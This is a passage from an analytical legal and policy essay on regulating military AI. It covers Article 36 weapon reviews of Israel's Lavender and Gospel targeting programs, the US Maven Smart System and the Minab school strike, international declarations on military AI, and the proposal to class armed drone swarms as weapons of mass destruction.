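Article 36 of Additional Protocol I offers another way to cover these programs that does not depend on autonomy. It requires states studying, developing, acquiring or adopting "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether its use would break international law in some or all circumstances. The Protocol does not define "weapon", "means" or "method of warfare".

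A program that recommends targets is arguably a "means" of warfare, though it is not a weapon in the ordinary sense because it does not injure anyone or destroy anything. Justin McClelland, a British officer who carried out legal reviews, proposed in 2003 that means include equipment that is not itself a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability" of a force. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, Buchan (2026) applies this definition to Lavender, the Gospel and Where's Daddy? and concludes that all three need legal review because they help people identify enemy forces and structures, even though humans make the final decisions.

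This reading could cover too much. Armies use maps, weather forecasts and ordinary spreadsheets when they plan attacks, and lawyers could not review all of them. Buchan excludes programs that only map terrain or help aircraft navigate. Klonowska (2022), writing on the ICRC's law and policy blog, offers a more precise set of tests:

- whether the item could lead a state to break international law;
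- whether it is integral to critical decisions, such as those about targets;
- whether it interprets or filters information, as target-recognition software does, instead of merely displaying it like a video camera;
- whether the armed forces intend to use it in the conduct of hostilities.

The Gospel appears to meet all of these tests even by the army's description, since it processes intelligence and suggests which objects an analyst should examine. Lavender probably meets them too. Lawyers could decide that the programs deserved a review without first settling how long officers spent on each name.

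Klonowska supports her case with the example of cyber operations. The Tallinn Manual, an experts' guide to the relevant law, calls for legal review of cyber means of warfare, even though code looks nothing like a conventional weapon and may cause harm only indirectly. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, also uses cyber reviews to help determine which AI tools need review and when. The comparison is limited because a list of names has no effect until someone acts on it, unlike malicious code that can disable a power station by itself.

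That difference is the main argument against including decision support. IHL already requires the people who plan and order attacks to verify their targets, and a review of their software would not relieve them of that duty. But errors in a widely used program can affect thousands of decisions, and an officer looking at one name may be unable to notice them. A review before deployment could examine the error rate across many cases. The case for review is therefore stronger, provided the rule covers only software that processes information for decisions about attacks.

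The ICRC treats AI built into a weapon as a means of warfare, and AI that influences how forces use their weapons as a "method". It wants states to review decision-support systems that affect the use of weapons, enable cyber operations or form part of detention operations.

The allegations about Lavender fit the idea of a method well. According to the officers, the decisive change came about two weeks into the war, when the army stopped treating the program as an aid and began adopting its lists automatically. The software itself may not have changed. Buchan thinks an existing means or method needs a new review after a material change. He distinguishes a method, a general way of using a weapon or means, from the tactics of particular soldiers. An army-wide decision to accept a program's targets would seem to qualify as a method.

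### Which states accept the argument

Blanchard and Bruun found in 2025 that states had not yet addressed systematically whether decision support needs review. The national positions that Buchan and Klonowska quote do not provide a clear yes:

| State | Position |
|---|---|
| United States | Reviews only weapons and weapon systems, as a matter of policy |
| Denmark | Reviews weapons, weapon systems and delivery systems |
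| Netherlands and Switzerland | Said in 2017 that what counts as a "means" apart from weapons was "up for debate" |
| Israel | Said in 2016 that reviews of new weapons were the best way to ensure that it used only lawful means |

The Netherlands and Switzerland agreed that a review of a missile should consider a targeting sensor installed in it. This would cover software inside a weapon, but not necessarily a separate program like Lavender that supplies targets for many weapons. The American position leaves a similar gap, and an old US Army regulation limits a weapon system to components that directly injure people or damage property.

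Israel and the United States are not parties to Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 does not bind them as a treaty rule. The United States also denies that the article reflects customary law, which would bind states that had not joined the treaty. Buchan argues that both countries must still check new means of warfare before using them, because they cannot otherwise meet their duty under Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions to respect and ensure respect for IHL. This duty to check is narrower than Article 36. It covers only compliance with IHL and requires a check only before deployment, when changing a system may be expensive.

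### What a review could achieve

Buchan writes that reviewers may approve a system with conditions instead of banning it, for example by restricting it to predictable environments. For a program like Lavender, they could require analysts to examine the underlying intelligence for every name, and require a new accuracy test whenever the army lowered the threshold. They could also forbid its use for people whose scores depended mainly on a phone that might have changed hands.

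Reviewers would still need to know why the program reached its results. Buchan warns that if nobody can explain a system's good test score, the system may be complying with the law by luck. A program trained before a war may also become less reliable once people flee their homes and exchange phones, as Gazans did.

Compliance is hard to check from outside because states usually keep the results of their reviews secret. More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, but fewer than 20 are known to review new weapons, according to an estimate Buchan cites. A duty to review Lavender would not by itself have let another government or a court see whether the army had reviewed it, let alone whether officers obeyed the conditions. Armies could keep records of each recommendation, the evidence an analyst opened and the time before approval. Records on a server, unlike those aboard a strike drone,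 survive the explosion, so investigators could examine them later if the army allowed it.

States have not decided where to negotiate rules on decision-support systems. Blanchard and Bruun describe three options: adding these systems to the talks on autonomous weapons, creating a separate process, or taking no specific approach. They consider each option defensible and recommend that states examine whether a separate process is needed. The first option would be difficult because Australia has already stated on record that it does not read paragraph 25 as covering decision support.

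In December 2024 the UN General Assembly asked for governments' views on military AI, particularly on uses other than autonomous weapons, and a later resolution led to informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for those exchanges, refers to Israel's "automated digital tools" in Gaza and notes that only some of them use AI. A rule that covered only AI could therefore miss a simpler program that helped officers choose whom to bomb, so it would be better to define the software by its role in targeting.

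## The Maven system in the Iran war

A rule based on a program's role in targeting would still need a name for what it covers, because "weapon" does not fit software that only advises. Like Lavender and the Gospel, the American Maven Smart System proposes targets, but it also helps staff choose an aircraft or missile, order the strike and assess the damage. A person makes each decision, so paragraph 25 does not apply. The widest category available is "military AI", which several international documents have used since 2023 and which would cover Maven regardless of how autonomous it is.

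### From a video feed to a strike order

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and the US data company Palantir replaced it. The project's main product is the Maven Smart System. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes it as a single map-based screen that combines intelligence from many sources. In 2024, US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed the system data from 179 sources.

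Image-recognition programs search satellite pictures and drone video and draw a yellow box around anything that may be a target. Staff can confirm or correct the label. When a user selects an object to attack, the software ranks the available aircraft and weapons by measures such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The user chooses one, orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result. According to the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, this work used to involve eight or nine systems, and people moved the data between them.

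Maven also contains a large language model, a program trained on text and code for general use rather than for military work. Palantir connects such models to Maven through its Artificial Intelligence Platform, and announced in November 2024 that it would use the platform to bring Claude, made by the US company Anthropic, to classified networks. CSIS reports that Claude has powered Maven's language functions since then, despite a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over the contract. Users can ask the model about documents they upload. A former technology chief of the programme said that such models can also look for patterns over time in thousands of objects detected by the image-recognition programs.

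Accounts of Claude's role in choosing targets conflict. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* states that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. But The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude does not directly create targets and works with Maven to identify points of interest. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a still smaller role, scanning and summarising documents. The two accounts of a smaller role are more plausible for the first day, because CENTCOM already had long lists of fixed targets in Iran.

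Claude may not have been the only such model in use. Akram-Boshar (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* that the government, while defending one of Elon Musk's data centres in court, acknowledged using his AI to enable strikes on Iran. Palantir says its software can work with models from different companies. A rule that classified particular language models as military would therefore be easy to get around. A model that summarises contracts for a law firm can be used for targeting, without modification, once someone connects it to the right data.

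### The school at Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. With Maven's help, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before the system existed. That morning, a strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that two American cruise missiles had hit the school, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

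Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian casualties, has produced the most detailed count of the dead. It identified 157 people by name, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Of these, 123 were children aged 13 or younger and 34 were adults, including 26 school staff. Airwars puts the total at between 157 and 168. The UN mission also reported 157 dead, 123 of them children. Iranian state media settled on 168 dead, according to the Associated Press, but a report carried by KEYT, a Californian television station, cites them as reporting 168 children and 14 adults. The Airwars count is the most reliable because it is based on identified individuals, though its researchers could not visit the site.

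The school stood on land that had once belonged to a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Iran had fenced off the land and converted it more than ten years earlier. Chennamkulath (2026) notes in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* that satellite images showed new walls, separate entrances, a playground and sports markings. American targeting records still listed the site as a Guard facility.

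One analyst had noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool. According to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised by The Decoder, the tool was not linked to the official target database, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entries. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the database. It is unclear whether CENTCOM used the military's optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind this target.

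Albergotti's sources blamed people, not AI. They said the compound was a "deliberate" target, meaning planners had selected it in advance, and had probably been on CENTCOM's list before the war. Reviewers normally check such targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because a closer comparison of satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

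Bloomberg later attributed more of the failure to AI. According to EconoTimes's summary of its report, people involved in the Pentagon's internal review said that Maven had recommended the site as a target for the first day. They also said that some CENTCOM personnel trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, an omission Bloomberg linked to staff cuts. A former Pentagon official interviewed by the Associated Press also blamed those cuts, along with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's emphasis on lethality. The cuts had also stopped one office's work on updating the "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and other protected sites.

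These explanations are compatible. The outdated record explains why the military thought the school was a base, and over-reliance on Maven would help explain why nobody questioned the record before the strike. Albergotti's point about what AI could have found is reasonable, but it concerns software set up to look for schools. If Bloomberg's sources are right, the software in use repeated the error and made it look like a new recommendation. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that such harm often came from unchecked false assumptions, and that AI which merely copies existing tasks can speed up such errors.

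Former officials told O'Connor that the AI-supported systems used in the war largely performed as programmed. In Minab's case, Maven may only have passed on what the database contained, but its design could still have been inadequate. A program that recommends sites for attack could warn users when a recommendation is based on a record that is many years old, but Lewis says that armed forces rarely ask for such features.

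The Pentagon has not published its findings. Investigators submitted them to CENTCOM in April, according to KEYT, and an official said the later delay was because investigators needed to examine failures that went back years. President Trump said in June that he had not read the report and did not think the United States was responsible, although several US officials had told reporters otherwise. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections. O'Connor wrote that it was still unreleased on 26 November. By comparison, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility for a mistaken strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021.

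The account of Maven's role therefore depends on unnamed officials, some of whom may have reasons to blame the software or the people using it. The legal criticism depends less on that account. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions, a duty that applies whatever tools an army uses. The UN mission went further and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

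### How much time a person had for each target

A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds. Many people worked at once, so each person could have spent longer than that on a target, but CENTCOM has not published how many people reviewed targets. A possible low estimate of that number comes from a series of exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. According to an assessment that CSIS quotes, a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the cell in the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff.

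The table assumes exactly 1,000 targets, 12-hour shifts, and staff who spend the whole shift reviewing targets that day:

| People reviewing targets | Staff time per target |
|---|---|
| 20, as in the exercise | 14 minutes |
| 100 | 72 minutes |
| 2,000, as in the Iraq war | 24 hours |

If the rules required two people to examine each target separately, each member of a staff of 20 would have about seven minutes per target. A single commander who approved every strike during one 12-hour shift would have 43 seconds for each, though several commanders probably shared the work.

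Reviewers would have had more time under other assumptions. If the same 20 people had also worked on the list for the previous 48 hours, they would have had about 43 minutes per target. Analysts had prepared many of the fixed targets long before that. The pace also fell after the first day. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. At that rate, a staff of 20 would have had 42 minutes per target.

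It is hard to accept CSIS's judgement that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour, at least when 20 people do the work of 2,000. Defenders of Maven can reply that the software saves time on clerical work rather than on judgement. Drew Cukor, the project's founding director, said that analysts once spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and only 3 per cent analysing it. If Maven removed all the collecting and left the analysis untouched, staff time per target would fall to 3 per cent of the old level. But going from 2,000 people to 20 for the same output cuts it to 1 per cent, so analysts would have a third as long to think about each target as before. The time split and the staffing figures are both rough, and the exercise cell handled urgent targets rather than a prepared list.

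Even the lowest of these averages gives a reviewer seven minutes per target, far longer than the 20 seconds an Israeli officer described for Lavender. Seven minutes might also have been enough to find the school, since Reuters found it in a scan of Iranian business listings. More time would have helped only if reviewers had used it to question the database's entry for the building. A definition or rule that set a minimum number of minutes per target would not ensure that they did. It would be better to require someone to check each site against recent images and public sources, for as long as that site needs.

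### The documents that cover military AI as a whole

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and issued a revised text that November. It describes AI broadly, as the ability of machines to perform tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence. The Pentagon said at the time that "military AI capabilities" included decision-support systems as well as weapons, and even software for payroll and recruitment, so the term clearly covers Maven.

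The Declaration appeared at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series that the Netherlands and South Korea started. Each summit has produced its own document. The same two countries then took the subject to the UN General Assembly, which adopted resolution 79/239 in December 2024. None of these documents is legally binding:

| Document | What it covers | Who backs it | What it asks of states |
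|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Military AI and autonomy, with a broad description of both | Nearly 60 states, including the United States but not China or Russia | Legal reviews, testing, training, senior oversight of "high-consequence" uses, and a way to switch systems off |
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, 2023 | AI in the military domain, with no precise definition | About 60 states, including the United States and China | Responsible use and further discussion |
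| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, 2024 | The same | About 60 states, including the United States but not China | Human responsibility, compliance with law, and human involvement in decisions on nuclear weapons |
| REAIM document, A Coruña, 2026 | The same | 35 of the 85 states attending, without the United States or China | Clear chains of command, risk assessment, testing, training, and sharing information on national oversight |
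| General Assembly resolution 79/239, 2024 | AI in the military domain, with no precise definition | 159 votes in favour, with Russia and North Korea against | Respect for international law at every stage of a system's life, and views on uses other than autonomous weapons |

The General Assembly effort has the broadest support of the three, but its 2024 resolution mostly restates that existing law applies and asks for governments' views. The Declaration has fewer supporters but much more specific commitments.

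Several of those commitments are directly relevant to Minab. States that endorse the Declaration commit to training the people who use or approve military AI, so that they understand its limits and do not simply defer to it. They also commit to testing systems for clearly defined uses and to having senior officials oversee those with high consequences. If Bloomberg's sources are right about overconfidence at CENTCOM, the United States fell short of commitments it had drafted itself. But the Declaration does not oblige a state to report on its compliance or to publish an investigation when something goes wrong, so another government that suspected a breach could do little more than ask about it.

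The REAIM summit in A Coruña, Spain, ended about three weeks before the war began. The number of supporters fell from about 60 to 35. It seems unlikely that governments were rejecting the category of military AI, because its scope had not changed since Seoul and the principles were still voluntary. The United States had endorsed the earlier documents under President Biden but declined this one under President Trump, so neither of the two largest military AI powers has endorsed the most recent REAIM principles.

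These documents are mainly about how states develop and use military AI. None limits who may own a system like Maven or pass it on, which matters because the software is spreading. CSIS estimates that Maven has roughly 80,000 users, based on a reported 20,000 in May 2025 and Palantir's statement that the number doubles every six months. NATO allies use it too. The Washington Institute mentions reports that CENTCOM used a similar tool to help Saudi Arabia develop targets in Yemen. A non-proliferation rule would have to specify whether sharing the tool's output counts as a transfer or only sharing the software does.

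### Payroll, weather and fuel

Critics object that such a broad category would also include software for logistics and weather forecasts. They read the Declaration correctly, since the Pentagon itself listed payroll. But a broad definition is a problem only if the rule attached to it is demanding, and the Declaration requires little. An army can reasonably test all of its software in proportion to the harm that errors could cause, which takes little work for a program that calculates wages. It would be absurd to ban the same program or to require an export licence or international inspection for it.

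It also begins to set a narrower test by referring to "high-consequence" applications, but it leaves each state to decide which ones qualify. Sorting whole products into high and low consequence would not work for Maven, because the same platform that ranks weapons for a strike also has a library of policies on sharing documents with foreign partners. AI's speed can also protect people. The Washington Institute reports that Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads US Air Force special operations, credited AI with cutting the time needed to get intelligence to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A rule that slowed such warnings to preserve human control would endanger crews without protecting any civilian.

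A definition could instead cover functions that identify, filter or rank people or objects for attack, or that recommend how to attack them. This would exclude payroll, the document library and software that schedules ammunition deliveries. Maven's fuel calculation would be covered when it helps choose which aircraft strikes a target, but not when it plans a supply flight. Weather software is harder to classify because a general forecast does not suggest attacking anyone, yet wind data can affect where a bomb lands and therefore how many civilians an estimate predicts it will kill. It would be sensible to test the forecast as part of that estimate without extending the definition to the weather service.

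A more serious problem is that "military AI" is also too narrow. The database that listed the school as a base was built in the 1980s and depends on manual entries, so a rule limited to AI would not cover it or an out-of-date no-strike list. Yet Maven's recommendations can only be as accurate as these records. The definition should therefore include the records that classify a place as a target or as protected, whether or not AI produces them. This would add a limited set of databases, not all the information an army holds.

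Some governments would answer that such duties slow down tools that could make attacks more accurate. The evidence for that benefit is still weak. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early American experiments with military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that they had reduced civilian harm. The analysis links the introduction of AI to an increase in civilian harm, though this does not prove that AI caused it. Lewis recommends assessing the effects of operations that involve AI, because an army cannot otherwise know whether its tools are making things better or worse.

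Maven could make such assessments easier, because a user can select a target, choose a weapon and order the strike in one program. Records like those suggested for Lavender could therefore cover the whole process and show how old the intelligence was. Outsiders would benefit only if the military had to disclose some of these records after a suspected mistake. The Associated Press reported that the US military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school in Minab had been struck.

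## The proposal to class armed drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction

Maven lets a small staff do targeting work that once took thousands of people. Drone swarms could similarly reduce the number of people needed to carry out an attack, because one person can direct many weapons at once. In *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, a study published by the US Air Force, Zachary Kallenborn (2020) argues that some swarms belong in the same category as nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. He limits the claim to armed swarms that move by themselves and select their own targets, which he argues could kill very large numbers of people and could not reliably tell civilians from soldiers.

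### What makes a group of drones a swarm

Drones form a swarm when they pursue a shared objective and change their behaviour in response to messages from one another. They can be miles apart and need not be identical. One may search for targets while others carry weapons, relay signals or act as decoys. If the swarm loses a drone, the rest can divide up its work. A person may still approve each shot, so a swarm is not necessarily an autonomous weapon.

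Kallenborn contrasts this with "drones en masse", where people coordinate the drones, either live or by programming their routes in advance. As the number of drones grows, an operator controlling them live soon cannot keep track of them all. In a swarm, the operator can assign one task, such as searching a valley, and the software divides it among the drones. But that software is harder to build, and the messages between drones give defenders another target. Jamming those messages can break up a swarm, whereas drones on preprogrammed routes don't send any.

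By this test, Operation Spiderweb was a mass launch, since Ukraine reported one operator for each of its 117 drones. Most light shows are also mass launches. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Kallenborn argues that swarms are easy to enlarge, citing the chipmaker Intel, which flew 100 drones together in 2016 and 2,018 in 2018. Yet his study notes that the drones at the 2018 Winter Olympics followed a program and did not communicate. Such displays are weak evidence that drones can make decisions together, though they are good evidence that a company can launch and position a thousand of them.

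### Coordination, mass launches and marketing

Ukraine's armed forces already use software that lets one person manage several drones at the front. According to *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026), the operator marks an area on a map and the system plans collision-free routes. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS. The operator can switch between them with a click and takes manual control only in the last minutes. One assault battalion doubled its cargo deliveries within a month of adopting the system.

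These drones carry supplies, not weapons. The ministry does not describe them exchanging information or reassigning tasks, so this may be a well-managed mass launch rather than a swarm in Kallenborn's sense. The Russian V2Us over Velykyi Burluk looked more like a swarm, but how they coordinated has still only been inferred.

The Pentagon announced in January 2017 that it had tested 103 small unarmed drones that made decisions collectively. InternetUA's *ШІ вперше керував бойовими дронами у системі рою* (2026), a Ukrainian news report from June, describes a more recent test of combat drones in Oklahoma by the US company Shield AI. One type of drone relayed radio signals for a second, faster type designed for strikes. The company's software recalculated routes and reassigned targets in flight without human intervention. This behavior meets the technical definition of a swarm, although the account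 comes from the company and describes a test rather than an attack.

Other American announcements are weaker evidence. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reported on 20 November 2026 in *Pentagon Announces Development of Software to Control Drone Swarms* (2026) that the Pentagon was developing software for one operator to control a mixed group of uncrewed systems, but this does not establish that the software works. StrategyPage's *American Drone Swarm* (2026) applies the word "swarm" to drones that the US company DZYNE launches from shipping containers, the smallest of which holds 16, but drones launched from the same container are a swarm only if they also communicate.

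Chinese companies had tested groups of 1,000 rotor drones and 119 fixed-wing drones by 2020, according to Kallenborn. Those flights are too old to show what China's armed forces can do in 2026. The totals also do not show whether the drones made decisions together or followed a script.

States have probably used small drone swarms in combat. Kallenborn's *Swarming Drones* names Israel as the first to do so, in May 2021. But there is no public evidence that any army has attacked with a fully autonomous swarm of a thousand or more drones, so the proposal concerns a weapon that states could plausibly build but whose effects no one has measured.

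### The 1948 definition and its open clause

The UN's Commission for Conventional Armaments defined weapons of mass destruction in 1948, though Kallenborn dates the definition to 1946. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons* (1990) reproduces the definition, which covers atomic explosives, weapons that use radioactive material, and chemical and biological weapons that can kill. It also covers any future weapon whose destructive effect is comparable to that of the atomic bomb or the others on the list.

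The Commission also received a proposal based only on scale. TIME's *Apocalypse, Up-to-Date* reported that a US adviser, Franklin Lindsay, wanted to include anything that could kill and destroy "on the scale of a plague, a flood, a famine or an earthquake". That wording would exclude a small chemical shell but could include a large fleet of ordinary bombers. The text the Commission chose keeps such bombers out by naming the existing weapons it covers, but it leaves the same problem unresolved for future weapons.

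Governments have found the open clause hard to use. In 1975 the Soviet Union proposed a general ban on new types of weapons of mass destruction, but Western states preferred to negotiate about particular weapons once they had been identified. In 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union jointly proposed a treaty on radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, but the negotiations never produced one. Radiological weapons were already on the 1948 list, so even agreement that a weapon belonged in the category did not lead to a specific ban.

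Support for prohibiting new types of weapons of mass destruction remains broad. In November 2026, the General Assembly's disarmament committee approved a Belarusian resolution against them. The Belarusian foreign ministry counted 177 states in favour, according to the Russian news site Life.ru's *177 стран ООН поддержали резолюцию о запрете нового оружия массового уничтожения* (2026). Russia and China were among the 20 sponsors. Opposing unspecified future weapons requires little of a government, but a vote to include drone swarms would affect weapons that several of the same governments are developing.

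### How Kallenborn applies the category to swarms

Kallenborn does not base his study on the 1948 clause because, he objects, chemical and biological weapons include poisons such as ricin, which an assassin used to kill the Bulgarian dissident Georgi Markov with a single pellet. If a new weapon only had to match that pellet's destructive effect, a handgun would qualify. He instead asks why governments treat weapons of mass destruction differently from other weapons, and finds three reasons: they cause far more harm, raise special moral concerns, and injure people in unusual ways, such as by disease or radiation.

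In his view, armed swarms meet the first criterion because an army can keep adding drones until the swarm passes any threshold for mass casualties. The AI researcher Stuart Russell, who presented the fictional film *Slaughterbots* at a UN meeting in 2017, made the same point: "you can launch as many as you want."

Only fully autonomous swarms meet the second criterion. If people choose the targets, Kallenborn sees no moral difference between a swarm and any other long-range weapon. Software choosing targets would have to tell a rifle from a rake through smoke or rain, and recognise when a soldier is wounded and no longer a lawful target. Kallenborn's *In Defense of ‘WMD’* adds a danger specific to swarms. If one drone mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military transport, it can pass the error to all the others.

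Swarms do not meet the third criterion, since their bombs and bullets injure people in the same ways as other conventional weapons. The argument therefore depends entirely on mass harm combined with poor discrimination.

Viveros Álvarez (2024) also takes up this classification in *Drone Swarms as Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a contribution to a symposium on the law of armed conflict. Weber (2023), in *Autonomous drone swarms and the contested imaginaries of artificial intelligence*, goes further and says that AI-based autonomous weapons in general have the potential of weapons of mass destruction.

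Classing armed drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction would have limited legal effect. The Outer Space Treaty and the Seabed Treaty restrict where states may place weapons of mass destruction but do not define the term, so they would apply to these swarms. No treaty bans all weapons of mass destruction on land, at sea or in the air, so a government that accepted the classification could still legally store a swarm and, subject to international humanitarian law, use it in battle. Kallenborn hopes the label would encourage new treaties, export controls and a norm against use.

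The proposal would also overlap with existing work on autonomous weapons. A fully autonomous armed swarm that can kill people already fits paragraph 25 of the UN experts' report, whose phrase "operating together" suits a swarm. Calling it a weapon of mass destruction would add a minimum swarm size and a stronger stigma.

### How harm grows with numbers

A simple model with invented inputs can show how much casualties depend on the number of drones and on the defence. Suppose that half of the drones that get past the defence cause one casualty each. One defence stops the first 200 drones and then runs out of ammunition. Another stops 90 per cent of the drones in any attack, however large.

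| Drones launched | Casualties if the defence stops the first 200 | Casualties if the defence stops 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 400 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 4,900 | 500 |

Increasing the swarm from 1,000 drones to 10,000 causes more than twelve times as many casualties against the first defence, because 1,000 drones are already enough to exhaust it, but only ten times as many against the second. Real attacks with the largest swarms would probably be less deadly than either column suggests, since people would take cover and later drones would find fewer of them.

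The model gives no natural threshold at which a swarm becomes a weapon of mass destruction, and Kallenborn concedes that states probably cannot fix an exact one. His rule of thumb is 1,000 drones, each carrying as much explosive as an M67 hand grenade. That is about 180 grams per drone, or 180 kg for the swarm. A 2,000-pound aircraft bomb contains more than twice as much. The swarm could still kill more people because it could deliver each charge to a different person, so total explosive power is not what makes it dangerous.

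### Three places to draw the line

A treaty could set its threshold by the number of armed drones, the number of drones per operator or the total payload. The next table compares five invented forces with invented limits of 1,000 armed drones, 100 drones per operator and one tonne of explosive.

| Force | Drones per operator | Total explosive | Over the count limit? | Over the operator limit? | Over the payload limit? |
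|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 small drones, one operator | 1,000 | 180 kg | Yes | Yes | No |
| 999 small drones, one operator | 999 | 180 kg | No | Yes | No |
| 1,000 small drones, each with a pilot | 1 | 180 kg | Yes | No | No |
| 50 heavy drones, one operator | 50 | 2,500 kg | No | No | Yes |
| 1,500 drones that intercept other drones, five operators | 300 | 150 kg | Yes | Yes | No |

A limit on the number of drones is the easiest of these to understand and to evade. Kallenborn expects that an adversary facing a limit of 1,000 might build a swarm of 999, but argues that the limit would still reduce the risk from a swarm of 10,000. This is fair if the limit restricts what a state can do in one attack, but not if the state can launch ten swarms of 999 at the same city. Because drones miles apart can belong to one swarm, those ten groups would count as a single swarm if their software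 lets them communicate with each other.

A limit on the number of drones per operator would come closer to addressing what is new about swarms. A thousand pilots must be trained, paid and willing to take part, and any of them can refuse to attack a crowd. Kallenborn suggests that researchers identify the swarm size at which human control becomes practically impossible, and that finding would give the limit a technical basis. An army could nominally comply by seating more people in front of screens, so the rule would have to count only people with enough time and information to judge an attack and stop it. Hurried approval of Lavender's targets would fail the same condition. A fully autonomous swarm would have no qualifying operators and would therefore exceed any limit.

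A limit on total payload comes closest to measuring destructive power, but it would miss the swarm of small drones that prompted the proposal and, on its own, would cover every large bomber. Kallenborn prefers a "swarm score" that combines the number of armed drones with the type and size of their munitions, as some war games score firepower. This would treat the 50 heavy drones and the 1,000 small ones more sensibly than any single limit. States would still have to agree on how many grenades equal one missile, and each would have reasons to favour a formula that excluded its own arsenal.

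None of the limits distinguishes attack from defence. The interceptors in the last row exceed two of them, although they are meant to destroy other drones. Exempting weapons that attack only uncrewed machines would help if the software could reliably tell a crewed aircraft from an uncrewed one.

### Would precision make a swarm acceptable?

Unlike a cloud of gas, a drone can aim at a particular target. Weber notes that the military and the arms industry present autonomous weapons as precise and clean. Kallenborn summarises a more careful academic argument for their precision, by the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who argues that machines may eventually distinguish soldiers from civilians better than people do because a robot can risk holding its fire, does not panic and can combine more sources of information.

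Kallenborn replies that this level of judgement will not be available in the near term, and that commanders might not accept losing expensive machines for the sake of caution. He also concedes that the setting matters, because warships at sea are easier to recognise than fighters in a village, and the risk to civilians is low where none are present.

These concessions weaken his classification. In his later article he calls fully autonomous swarms "inherently" unable to tell civilian from military targets, but in his study he says that future technology may solve the problem. If so, a software update could turn a weapon of mass destruction into a conventional weapon with no change to the hardware, which is impossible for nerve gas or nuclear bombs. His judgement also rests on the technology of 2020. Image recognition has improved since then, though no weapon, including the V2U, has been publicly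 shown to recognise a wounded soldier.

A more serious problem with relying on poor discrimination is that it would exclude some swarms that do the kind of harm the category exists to prevent. Kallenborn warns that a government could use autonomous swarms for genocide by selecting people by visible ethnic features. A swarm that did this accurately would discriminate very well, so his technical test would exclude it. The better argument for special treatment is that one person, or a very small group, could kill thousands of people without anyone else's cooperation. That argument applies to accurate and inaccurate swarms alike, and it supports a limit on drones per operator.

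### Defences and conventional bombing

Armies can already shoot down or jam drones and hang nets to catch small ones. Kallenborn cites an inventory of 537 counter-drone systems on the market, far more than the options for surviving a nuclear attack. He accepts that swarms are an unreliable strategic deterrent because of these defences, and poor weapons for secret assassination because they are noisy and visible.

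Drone swarms are less certain to succeed against military targets. Kallenborn describes Loc Pham's model of an attack on an American destroyer by four Israeli Harpy drones and four commercial drones. The drones overwhelmed the ship's existing defences and were likely to score four hits, but available jamming equipment could reduce that number considerably. Pham modelled a mass launch rather than a swarm, so the result is little evidence of how much drones gain from communicating with each other.

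Civilians in a market or a refugee camp have no such defences. Governments also class chemical weapons as weapons of mass destruction, even though masks and suits protect against some of them. The existence of defences is therefore a poor reason to reject the classification, though it does justify doubting estimates that assume every drone reaches a victim.

The comparison with conventional bombing is a harder objection to answer. The firebombing of Dresden and Tokyo killed enormous numbers of people, but the UN definition does not cover ordinary bombs. Kallenborn quotes the philosopher C. A. J. Coady, who holds that conventional bombing "need not be as indiscriminate as this", whereas weapons of mass destruction seem made to violate the distinction between soldiers and civilians. A swarm sent against ships in open water need not be indiscriminate either, so Coady's distinction fits gas and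 large nuclear weapons much better than it fits drones.

One objection to the comparison is that a swarm of two drones would not cause mass destruction. Kallenborn answers that almost any traditional weapon of mass destruction can also be reduced to a trivial size, which is true of ricin. But chemical weapons are banned in any quantity, under a treaty with its own definition, while his proposal depends on a threshold because he does not want to ban swarms of two drones.

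### Would the label lose its meaning?

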